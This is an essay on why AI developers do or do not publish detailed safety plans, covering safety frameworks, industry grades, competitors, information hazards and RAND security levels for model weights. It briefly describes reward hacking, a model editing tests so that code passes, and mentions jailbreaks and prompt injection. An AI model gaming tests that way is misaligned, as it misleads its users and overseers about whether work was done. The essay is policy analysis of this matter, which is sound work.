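# The costs of publishing detailed AI safety plans

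## What developers publish about safety, and what they leave out

A safety plan is an AI developer's account of what it will do, in what order and under what conditions, to keep its present and future systems safe. The companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish a great deal about safety, such as policies, test results, risk estimates and lists of goals. They also aim to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, but none of them has published a complete plan for keeping such a system safe.

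If a company published its plan for managing the risks of superintelligence, researchers could look for mistakes, governments could prepare, and everyone would have something to hold the company to. OpenAI's own tests did not detect that a 2025 update made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued that outside experts might have caught the problem. A company that says it can manage the risks but doesn't publish its plan may have good reasons to keep parts of it back, or it may have no plan, and outsiders have trouble telling which.

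### The documents in use

The best known kind of safety document is the safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. In its Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026), for example, Google DeepMind names levels of capability, such as in helping someone make a biological weapon, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company tests its models against those levels and describes the protections that should follow. Twelve developers had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models. A reader learns from a framework what the developer will test for and, roughly, how it will respond to a bad result.

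In a system card, a developer reports how a single model release, or a small family of models, did on safety tests and what safeguards it has. A recent example is OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Zvi, in his weekly newsletter (*AI #195*), promised to review in November 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, summarizes the earlier card for GPT-5. OpenAI ran automated and in-depth tests in three categories of risk, and its internal Safety Advisory Group read the results. The group concluded that one version of the model had reached the company's "High" threshold, so it needed safeguards before release.

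Risk reports estimate how much danger remains across a developer's models once safeguards are in place. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Each report must include the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, an estimate of the remaining risk for each way things could go wrong, a review of past decisions, and a comparison with the risk from other companies' systems. It must also weigh risks against benefits, which shows readers why the company went ahead.

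Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. The roadmap is the closest of these documents to a plan because it covers future work. The company grades itself on the goals and doesn't treat them as binding.

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required one before the general release of any model that had reached a danger level. An internal council had to approve each safety case, so the intended readers were inside the company.

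Most of these documents can be redacted before publication. Future of Life Institute researchers collected the developers' redaction terms. OpenAI reserves the right to redact for security or proprietary reasons, and xAI for public safety, national security and intellectual property. Meta redacts to protect trade secrets or as the law allows, and promises to explain why when it can do so without creating undue risk. Anthropic goes furthest in defining when redactions are significant. It counts a risk report as "significantly redacted" if a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider the missing information important in judging the overall level of risk.

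### What a complete plan would also contain

A developer could publish all five kinds of document, unredacted, and still leave out most of what a safety plan needs.

Research comes first, because no method for controlling a superhuman system has been proven yet. A developer with a plan would say which methods it is relying on, what result would show that one had failed, and what it would try next. Developers do publish papers on individual methods, such as interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and monitoring the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. One expert reviewer for the Index objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". A company that detects a problem can still act on it, but a plan would have to say what the company would do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the same gap on a smaller scale. One of its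 safeguards against misuse is "robustness", which means that users can't extract a dangerous capability because the model refuses and resists their attempts to trick it. This describes the intended result without saying how OpenAI would achieve it.

METR found that eleven of the twelve frameworks covered protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The frameworks set out standards or intentions. A plan would add what the company has built, what it will build and by when, and which attackers it expects to stop. The Index researchers couldn't assess spending on protecting weights because companies rarely disclose it.

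A plan would also state the conditions for stopping, precisely enough that an outsider could tell when the company had met them. In METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Those counts now overstate the industry's commitments, because by July 2026 the Index reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause, Anthropic by rewriting its RSP. The reviewers also complained that companies rarely gave numerical thresholds.

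Developers publish even less about their dealings with governments, such as when they would warn officials and what they would ask them to do. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has no written requirement to notify any outside body if tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind provides for telling the authorities when a model reaches a danger level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but confidentiality and proprietary considerations may limit what it shares.

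Developers also leave out what they would do if a rival were ahead. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, OpenAI in a June statement titled *Built to Benefit Everyone: Our Plan*, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But all of these calls depend on several companies in several countries stopping together on terms that each can verify, and none specifies what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. A plan also has to cover the case in which the others refuse. This seems to be the most important omission, because a company is most likely to drop its other commitments when its rivals won't stop.

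Developers also need a plan for what to do if they succeed. In December 2026, OpenAI and others in the field were saying that they didn't want to hand the future over to AI systems. Zvi replied in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", arguing that a company has little justification for building a superintelligence if it can't say what it would do with one that worked as intended.

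### The criticism that no developer has a plan

The most systematic version of this criticism comes from the Index. Its newest edition, published in July 2026, uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. Most of that evidence was public, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The experts chose their own weights within each domain, and the Institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall result and the three domains most relevant to published plans.

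| Developer | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
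| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The "existential safety" domain covers strategy for systems at or above human level. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy", and scored them above the rest only for their research and their support of outside researchers. Anthropic's D+ therefore reflects that work rather than part of a plan. Anthropic could still earn a B+ for information sharing because that domain rewards such things as publishing the standing instructions given to a model, a description of its intended behaviour, and replies to voluntary reporting schemes. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, a reviewer, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades.

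Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. A panel with different priors could easily have raised a grade from a C to a B. The finding that no company has published an explicit strategy is more reliable than the grades, because a company could refute it by pointing to a published strategy.

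Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models, which customers can download, adapt and fit with their own controls. It also said that it is dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe. That's a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it isn't a strategy for a model that would be dangerous whoever used it. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told AFP his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer. Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey either.

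Chinese developers rarely publish even ordinary safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun). It found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine models had those results available at or before launch, The Indian Express reported. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. SemiAnalysis used a fairly lenient standard, counting any test of toxicity, privacy or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but not a general claim that the company had evaluated the model.

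The 857 releases must include many small or old models that nobody would expect to be dangerous, and SemiAnalysis gave no matching figure for American companies. The developers may also have tested in private. Chinese rules require security assessments before some services launch, so a regulator may know things that the public doesn't. It is harder to discount SemiAnalysis's other finding, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

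### Withheld, unwritten or premature

Publishing a full plan would have drawbacks. Competitors could use whatever was valuable in it, a loss that economists call a proprietary cost. Thieves and hostile states could learn what the developer guards and where its defenses are weak. Some true information does harm simply by spreading, which is called an information hazard. A plaintiff's lawyer could show a jury the company's own risk estimate as proof that it knew about the danger. There are also sensible steps that no executive wants to announce to voters, staff or the current government. Finally, a public promise is hard to change, even after the company learns it was a mistake.

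A developer faces these costs only if it has something to publish. If it says nothing about, for example, what it would do if a rival pulled ahead, it may have written a plan and withheld it, or it may never have written one. It may also have considered the matter and decided that a plan would be premature, because too much depends on systems that nobody has built yet.

There is some evidence for each. Anthropic says it shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, so a fuller document exists wherever the public copy has gaps. Other plans may not have been written. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer in 2025 that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the level of security it would need by 2026 if its chief executive's forecast for powerful AI was right. The frameworks themselves contain the case for waiting. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by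 saying that the understanding of frontier risk is still developing, and Anthropic's 2025 policy left the safeguards for its higher danger levels undefined, with a promise to define them later.

Outsiders can't tell whether a company has done safety work without publishing it or hasn't done the work at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and Transformer noted that during those weeks it was unclear whether the company had tested the model at all. Publishing the results ended that uncertainty, but there may never be a similar release that shows whether a company has a plan for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its researchers find it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy when they grade companies, because companies control what they disclose.

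A company that has published no safety plan may be withholding one, may not have written one, or may think it too early to write one, and each case calls for a different response. If the company is withholding a plan, the main issue is the harm that publishing it could do, and showing it to a trusted reader under a duty of confidence might solve much of the problem. If nobody has written a plan, there is nothing for secrecy to protect, and a demand to see one could be useful mainly because it would make someone write it. A company that thinks a plan premature can still say what it is waiting to learn and by what point it must decide, without revealing much to a competitor or a thief.

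A company without a plan also has an incentive to imply that it has a secret one, so citing confidentiality is weak evidence that a plan exists. A single company probably has some plans that it withholds and others that it hasn't written. Detailed security measures are probably written down, because staff have to carry them out every day, but kept private. It may in fact be too early to choose research bets for systems several generations away. The plan for what to do if a rival is ahead seems the most likely to be unwritten, because writing it would force executives to decide in advance which commitments they would give up.

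## What competitors learn from a published safety plan

Publishing a safety plan has a proprietary cost when it helps competitors catch up. First, a rival has to learn something new from the plan, such as which safety methods work, which ones the company tried and gave up on, or how it divides its staff and computing power. Then the rival has to use that information, by copying a method or skipping work it now expects to fail. If this saves enough time, the rival finishes a comparable model sooner, and the company has fewer months to sell something nobody else offers.

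The failed methods described in a safety plan could be as useful to a rival as the successful ones. Rivals can often learn about a successful method eventually from a product or a paper, but they may never hear about a failed experiment and could spend months and a lot of computing power repeating it.

A rival may gain nothing from a published plan, because it already knows what is in the plan or doesn't have the chips and engineers to use it. A company's lead also comes partly from its data centres and customers, so publishing puts at risk only the part of the lead that depends on knowledge in the plan. Reading the company's conditions for stopping, for example, wouldn't teach a rival how to build anything, although the rival could prepare a sales campaign for the day the company had to pause.

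### Safety research that also improves products

Most of the proprietary cost probably comes from the research in a plan, because research that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers from a model, many times over. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

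Researchers intended RLHF to make models do what people want. It also turned language models, which had been trained to continue text, into chatbots that answer questions. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, says this made AI companies profitable and led to more research on capabilities, though people still argue about the overall effect. If one company had kept RLHF to itself, it might have had the only good chatbot for a while.

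Work on reward hacking is also useful for both safety and products. A model hacks its reward when it scores well on a task without doing it, for example by editing the tests that a program must pass instead of fixing the program. Safety researchers worry that more capable models might cheat in more dangerous ways, and customers dislike the cheating because it leaves them with software that doesn't work. A company that found a reliable way to prevent reward hacking would have a better product, and the essay suggests that it might not want to share the method with competitors.

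### Evidence that companies withhold safety knowledge

The most detailed evidence comes from self-driving cars. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied why companies developing these cars rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people at twelve organisations, for 50 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees were mostly engineers and researchers who worked with driving data, and three had academic affiliations.

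They all agreed that sharing data would be useful. One thought it was "crazy" how many autonomous cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over. They mainly worried about what a competitor could work out from the data, including how a company defines a dangerous event, how it builds its machine learning systems and where its cars fail. They saw privacy and the cost of handling the data as lesser obstacles, since most of their companies already blurred faces and had ways to reduce the volume.

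One team, for instance, had realised that a person lying on the ground is a good indication that a car has hit someone on a bicycle or motorcycle. A competitor that saw the team's labels would get that idea without having to work it out. Another interviewee said that his company's data came partly from prototypes and sensors that it had never released. A third described a department of 600 to 700 people who labelled data, which helps explain why companies think of the result as their property.

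Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, because companies were too protective of their intellectual property for open recruitment, and the interviews covered only Western views. Many interviewees thought their own company led in some kind of safety data work, but the researchers didn't measure whether a competitor had ever gained from shared crash data.

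A safety plan is less detailed than a crash database, so a competitor would learn less from each page. But a developer that published a complete plan would disclose some of the information the car companies feared revealing by accident, such as what it counts as dangerous and where its systems fail.

There is some direct evidence from AI companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI and often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large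 language models, in 2017.

*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) notes that the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* (Sherwood News) reports that researchers also said the company held back work that made Google's models look weaker than others. An unflattering test result would help a rival sell its models, though not build them. The same researchers said DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as protecting a lead.

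The embargo covered generative AI papers in general, and these accounts don't say how many safety papers it delayed. For safety research in particular, there are only anecdotes from staff, all from mid-2025 or earlier, and the companies may have changed their rules since. *On closed-door AI safety research* collected several:

- Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished.
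- Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk. He also allowed that the average colleague might feel more pressure than he did.
- Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk.
- A prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff said in late 2023 that its policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that not everything came out.

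French-Owen and Gao could both be right, since French-Owen saw mostly work on practical problems such as hate speech and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), while Gao was talking about existential risk. None of these four accounts shows that anyone withheld anything because of competition. *On closed-door AI safety research* concludes that most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished for more mundane reasons. Papers take a long time to write, and a small engineering improvement may not seem worth one.

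### How long secrecy protects a lead

A company loses less by publishing if its rivals would soon have found out anyway. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals find out. They generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

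A year is a long time in AI, where a leading model may be out of date within months. If AI secrets lasted as long as the ones Mansfield studied, many would be obsolete before competitors learned them. They may not last that long, because researchers move between companies and talk to each other. One former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

Rivals can also learn from a company's product, without needing a published safety plan. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is often much cheaper than starting from scratch. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies have been sharing information to catch Chinese competitors distilling their models. An unnamed source said US officials estimate that the practice costs American labs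 billions of dollars a year in profit. But a rival that copies a model's answers doesn't learn which experiments failed or what the company will build next. It may not get the safeguards either, and the American labs have warned that foreign adversaries could use distillation to build models without them.

Managers in other industries think secrecy works. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of managers at 1,478 research labs in American manufacturing. The managers estimated the share of their recent innovations for which each form of protection had been effective. For new products, secrecy and lead time (being first to market) each averaged just over 50%, and patents came last among the main methods. 24% of managers said their main reason for leaving an invention unpatented was the information they would have to disclose. A patent gives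 the firm a legal monopoly in return for disclosure. A company that publishes its safety plan gets no such right, although it may gain trust if customers and investors would otherwise assume the worst.

The managers surveyed by Cohen and colleagues clearly favoured secrecy for protecting new processes, which outsiders rarely see. Much of a safety plan describes processes, such as how the company trains, tests and monitors its models, so secrecy might protect a plan better than it protects a chatbot feature that anyone can try. But the managers were rating their own firms' secrecy, and they may have rated it too highly because a firm doesn't always find out when a secret has leaked. Cohen and colleagues also note that their percentages count innovations without weighing their value, and one very valuable method could account for most of what a company loses by publishing its plan.

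Competitors don't put published knowledge to use immediately. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to track how scientific papers spread through the American economy. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for papers and 4.8 years for the same firms' technology. AI researchers surely read each other's work faster, but a competitor still needs time to rebuild what it has read about.

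The cost of publishing a safety plan depends heavily on how quickly rivals can use it. Suppose a company is 12 months ahead of its rivals and each month of its lead is worth $50 million. If it publishes its plan and rivals need three months to put what they read into practice, its lead shrinks to three months. The nine lost months cost it 9 × $50 million = $450 million.

Now suppose that the secret would have leaked after six months anyway. The rivals would still need three months to use it, so they would catch up in month nine. Publishing at the start lets them catch up in month three. The company loses six months of its lead, which makes the cost $300 million. In general, if the secret would have lasted *t* months, then

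cost of publishing = $50 million × (*t* or 9, whichever is smaller).

Publishing a secret that would otherwise have leaked after a year, roughly as Mansfield found, would cost the full $450 million. Publishing one that a departing employee would have taken to a rival after two months would cost only $100 million. These figures also assume that the whole nine months depends on what is in the plan. If only a fifth of it does, the $450 million falls to $90 million.

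Delaying publication can also reduce the competitive harm. If the secret would have leaked after six months anyway, a company that publishes after a six-month embargo, like the one at Google DeepMind, loses nothing by publishing. The delay does hurt outsiders, because a plan that comes out six months late may describe safeguards for a model that people are already using.

### Whether a developer should want rivals to copy it

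A developer worried about catastrophe should want its rivals to copy its safeguards, because a rival's dangerous model could harm everyone, including the developer. If the developer keeps a technique private, a competitor may release a model that the technique would have made safer, and safety teams at different companies may waste time repeating each other's work.

Sandhaus and colleagues cite as a precedent Volvo's decision to let other car manufacturers use its patented seat belt, which has reportedly saved millions of lives. Volvo gave up an advantage by sharing the design, but the design didn't help competitors make faster cars.

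Published AI safety research might help competitors advance faster. A competitor that copied RLHF would get a more obedient model and a much better product, which would help pay for the next model. Even a method with no commercial use could speed up a rival by saving it the work of developing its own. *On closed-door AI safety research* mentions denying rivals this saving as a possible benefit of secrecy. A company that can't copy has to build its own safety team, so it may understand its methods better and have fewer people free to work on capabilities. Secrecy only has this benefit if the company would do the safety work at all. A company that faces no pressure from customers or regulators could release the less safe model instead.

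I think the disagreement mostly comes down to whether a safeguard also improves the product.

If a published safeguard also improves the product, rivals will copy it, and the publisher will lose some of its lead. If the safeguard only costs money, for instance by slowing the model down or turning away paying customers, rivals have little reason to copy it. The publisher then keeps almost all of its lead, but the world may not get any safer until a law or a large customer requires the safeguard.

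A company might also keep an expensive safeguard private because, if it published the safeguard, critics would ask why it wasn't using it. Or it might expect stricter laws and want to be the first to comply with them. Both motives are commercial and neither protects the public, so a company that says it fears catastrophe would have trouble defending them.

### What the companies already share with each other

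Companies can lower the proprietary cost by sharing safety information privately and limiting what the recipients do with it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs a scheme of this kind. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and the fullest public account of it is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Six companies take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

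- **Weaknesses in models**, such as new jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data.
- **Threats to models**, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with one.
- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving defenses, designing tests or creating training data that closes a known safety gap. A company that learns about a competitor's weakness isn't supposed to use it to win customers. These limits are probably hard to enforce in some cases, since training data that closes a safety gap could also make a model more useful.

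Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", according to its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies but hasn't given examples that an outsider could check.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers much less than a safety plan. Members tell each other about dangers and flaws, but the agreement's three categories don't include research priorities, conditions for stopping or what a company would do if a rival were ahead. The agreement also leaves out xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, though the Forum wants to try sharing with companies outside its membership. The Forum kept the scope narrow on purpose, partly to keep companies taking part, and acknowledges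 that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage.

Three of the members may be going further. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). He gave no details of the work (InfoCom, *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI*, 2026). Lawyers have warned that coordination among the largest labs could count as restricting output and so break American competition law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety work, but Lehane didn't think the companies needed one.

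Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. Sharing safety methods privately among those labs would not address his objection, but publishing them would at least let smaller companies use the same methods to meet the rules.

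## What attackers and hostile states learn from a published safety plan

If a developer publishes its safety plan so that smaller companies can use it, thieves and foreign intelligence services can read it too. Details about security might help someone steal a model, details about safeguards might help someone misuse one, and details about when the developer would stop might help a hostile government decide when to speed up.

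The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His paper is a catalogue of such risks. He didn't try to work out how common they are or whether the benefits of openness outweigh them, so a developer can't justify withholding a passage just by showing that it fits one of his categories. Four of them apply to safety plans fairly directly:

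- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Some of the questions that developers use to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons could be data hazards.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Sometimes people only need to learn that something is possible, so the news that a model can do a dangerous task may set them looking for a way to make it do so.
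- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. An attacker has countless ways to do harm and has to search for a good one. A developer that ranks the worst things its model could do shortens the search.
- A signalling hazard comes from what a statement reveals about the person making it. If a plan is precise about everything except security, readers may guess that the security is poor.

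Secrecy can also reveal information. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer that suddenly redacts a section it used to publish may draw attention to it in the same way.

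### Thieves, misusers and rival states

A published safety plan might help someone steal a model's weights by revealing where the developer keeps copies, who can reach them, or which protections it hasn't finished. A thief gets the result of the model's training without paying for it, and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

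People who want to misuse a model can usually open an account rather than steal it. They would like to know what the developer tests for, what makes it block a user and which subjects its safeguards cover badly. They can learn some of this by trying, which takes little effort, so the developer probably can't keep a public model's behaviour secret for long. It may be able to keep its methods for investigating suspicious accounts secret for longer, because users don't see that work. Even *On closed-door AI safety research*, which criticises companies for withholding safety work for commercial reasons, accepts that they shouldn't publish successful attacks on the safeguards of capable models already in use. It also raises the worry that published safety research, which would include plans, could enter the training data of the models it concerns and influence how they behave.

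A rival state would want to know how far ahead an AI developer is and what would make it pause development. Public test scores partly show the developer's lead, but they don't cover unreleased models. A plan with dates and capability thresholds could supply that information. If a government knew that a developer would pause at a certain capability level, it could push its own companies to reach that level during the pause.

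In the game of chicken, which Bostrom discusses, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who could credibly commit to going straight would win, because the other would rather lose than crash. A developer that publishes an unconditional promise to stop is like a driver who announces in advance when they will swerve. Bostrom uses the term "commitment hazard" for the risk that information will weaken a party's ability to commit credibly. He suggests that the superpowers may have kept their strategies somewhat ambiguous during the Cold War for related reasons.

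But secrecy is a problem if a developer wants its rival to stop too, because companies can't arrange a joint pause without telling each other what would trigger it. The effect of publishing a plan depends on what the developer promises. Promising to stop at a certain level if the rival does too gives the rival a reason to stop, while promising to stop regardless gives it a reason to continue, at least if it is close enough to catch up.

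### The case against secrecy from computer security

Cryptographers have long distrusted relying on secret methods. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that an army's cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learns the method, so that only the key needs to be secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". An encyclopedia entry, *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023), contrasts the rule with "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers not knowing how a defence works.

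The principle suggests that a safeguard in a safety plan is weak if it would fail as soon as someone described it. If a developer keeps all its safeguards secret, outside experts can't examine them, so the developer may not find out which ones are weak.

Security researchers use a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and gives the maker time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The delay protects users during the repair, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the flaw. An AI developer could similarly describe each weak point in its safety plan after fixing it.

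Kerckhoffs's principle, that a security method should be safe to reveal as long as the key stays secret, works best when the secret part is easy to replace. A developer can change a leaked password the same day, but it can't quickly change the layout of a data centre or the list of people who know how its security works. Those details are part of the method, but they are almost as sensitive as a key and much harder to replace. A developer should therefore design its security on the assumption that attackers know them, but still not publish them.

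### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) wrote in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers have borrowed much of their thinking about publication from debates over software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that nobody should assume the same of AI research, and set out the factors that determine which side publication helps more.

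How much a published safety plan helps attackers depends partly on "counterfactual possession", meaning whether they would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, and on whether they can use it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to use the information but wouldn't have found it themselves. For example, an amateur may not understand a description of a weakness in a data centre, while a leading intelligence service may already have found the weakness.

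Defenders also gain little from information they already had or can't use. After they understand a weakness, they still need to find a solution and get it to everyone at risk.

The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe summarise, tried to explain why soldiers and programmers tend to disagree about secrecy. An army that reveals its troops' positions tells the enemy a lot and gets little help in return. Programmers who publish their code may tell attackers little they couldn't have discovered, and many other people can help fix it. A safety plan contains both kinds of information. A description of the guards around a data centre is more like troop positions, while an argument that a certain test would detect a dangerous model is more like code, because outside researchers can look for the mistake.

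Shevlane and Dafoe expected fixes to come more slowly in AI than in software. A software maker can often repair a flaw by changing some code and sending out an update. A model's weaknesses are harder to remove because its behaviour comes from training rather than from code that someone can correct. The developer can train it to resist known attacks, but similar ones may still work, and stolen copies can't be updated. Some problems also need changes outside the model. If a model can imitate voices convincingly, for example, banks may need another way to check who is calling.

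Publishing a weakness in a hosted model's safeguards might work much like publishing a software flaw, provided the developer has a fix. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can even add a safeguard for every customer at once, while a software maker may have to wait for customers to install an update. Publishing a weakness that helps thieves steal the model's weights is much more dangerous, because the theft can't be undone.

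### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
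| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND concluded in mid-2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary measures didn't exist yet, and RAND thought developing and installing them might take about five years. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026.

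Companies don't usually say which security level (SL) they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker said this was "of course not publicly stated anywhere". This is one person's estimate and may be out of date. If it was right, most of these companies couldn't reliably have stopped an ordinary operation by a leading state-backed group.

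A developer with gaps in its security has a good reason not to describe them. RAND points out that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a thief who learns about the gap may be able to avoid the stronger defences. If closing the gap requires new hardware, the developer might need to keep it quiet for years, compared with the 90 days a software maker may need for a flaw.

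Some security measures also depend on secrecy. RAND's requirements for SL4 include treating details of the system that protects the weights as sensitive and discussing them only in secure places. At SL3, RAND suggests placing decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when opened, and keeping their locations from most employees, though it adds that many experts think decoys don't work. Keeping decoys secret doesn't break Kerckhoffs's rule as long as the other defences would hold after an attacker learned about them. RAND asks for four independent layers of security at SL4, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

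A developer could still publish the security level it has reached and the date by which it expects to reach the next one. RAND wanted its levels to give companies and policymakers a shared language. A government could use that information to see, for instance, that a company planned to train a model that needed SL4 protection a year before it expected to reach that level. Thieves could also compare the levels and choose the least protected company with a good enough model. That is a real risk, but it also gives the company a reason to improve its security.

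### Whether the thieves already know

The most capable thieves may already know what a developer is hiding. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors in 2026 about states trying to get at its proprietary data, people getting jobs there under false identities, and outsiders pressuring employees to share secrets. Any of them might be able to read an internal safety plan.

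Research know-how may leak even more easily than weights. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 specialists about how developers could protect it. The specialists thought that even weak attackers could exploit human sources, including employees who say too much in casual conversation or at conferences. An important idea may be short enough to overhear in a phone call. Parts of a safety plan, such as the level at which a company would stop, are probably short enough too.

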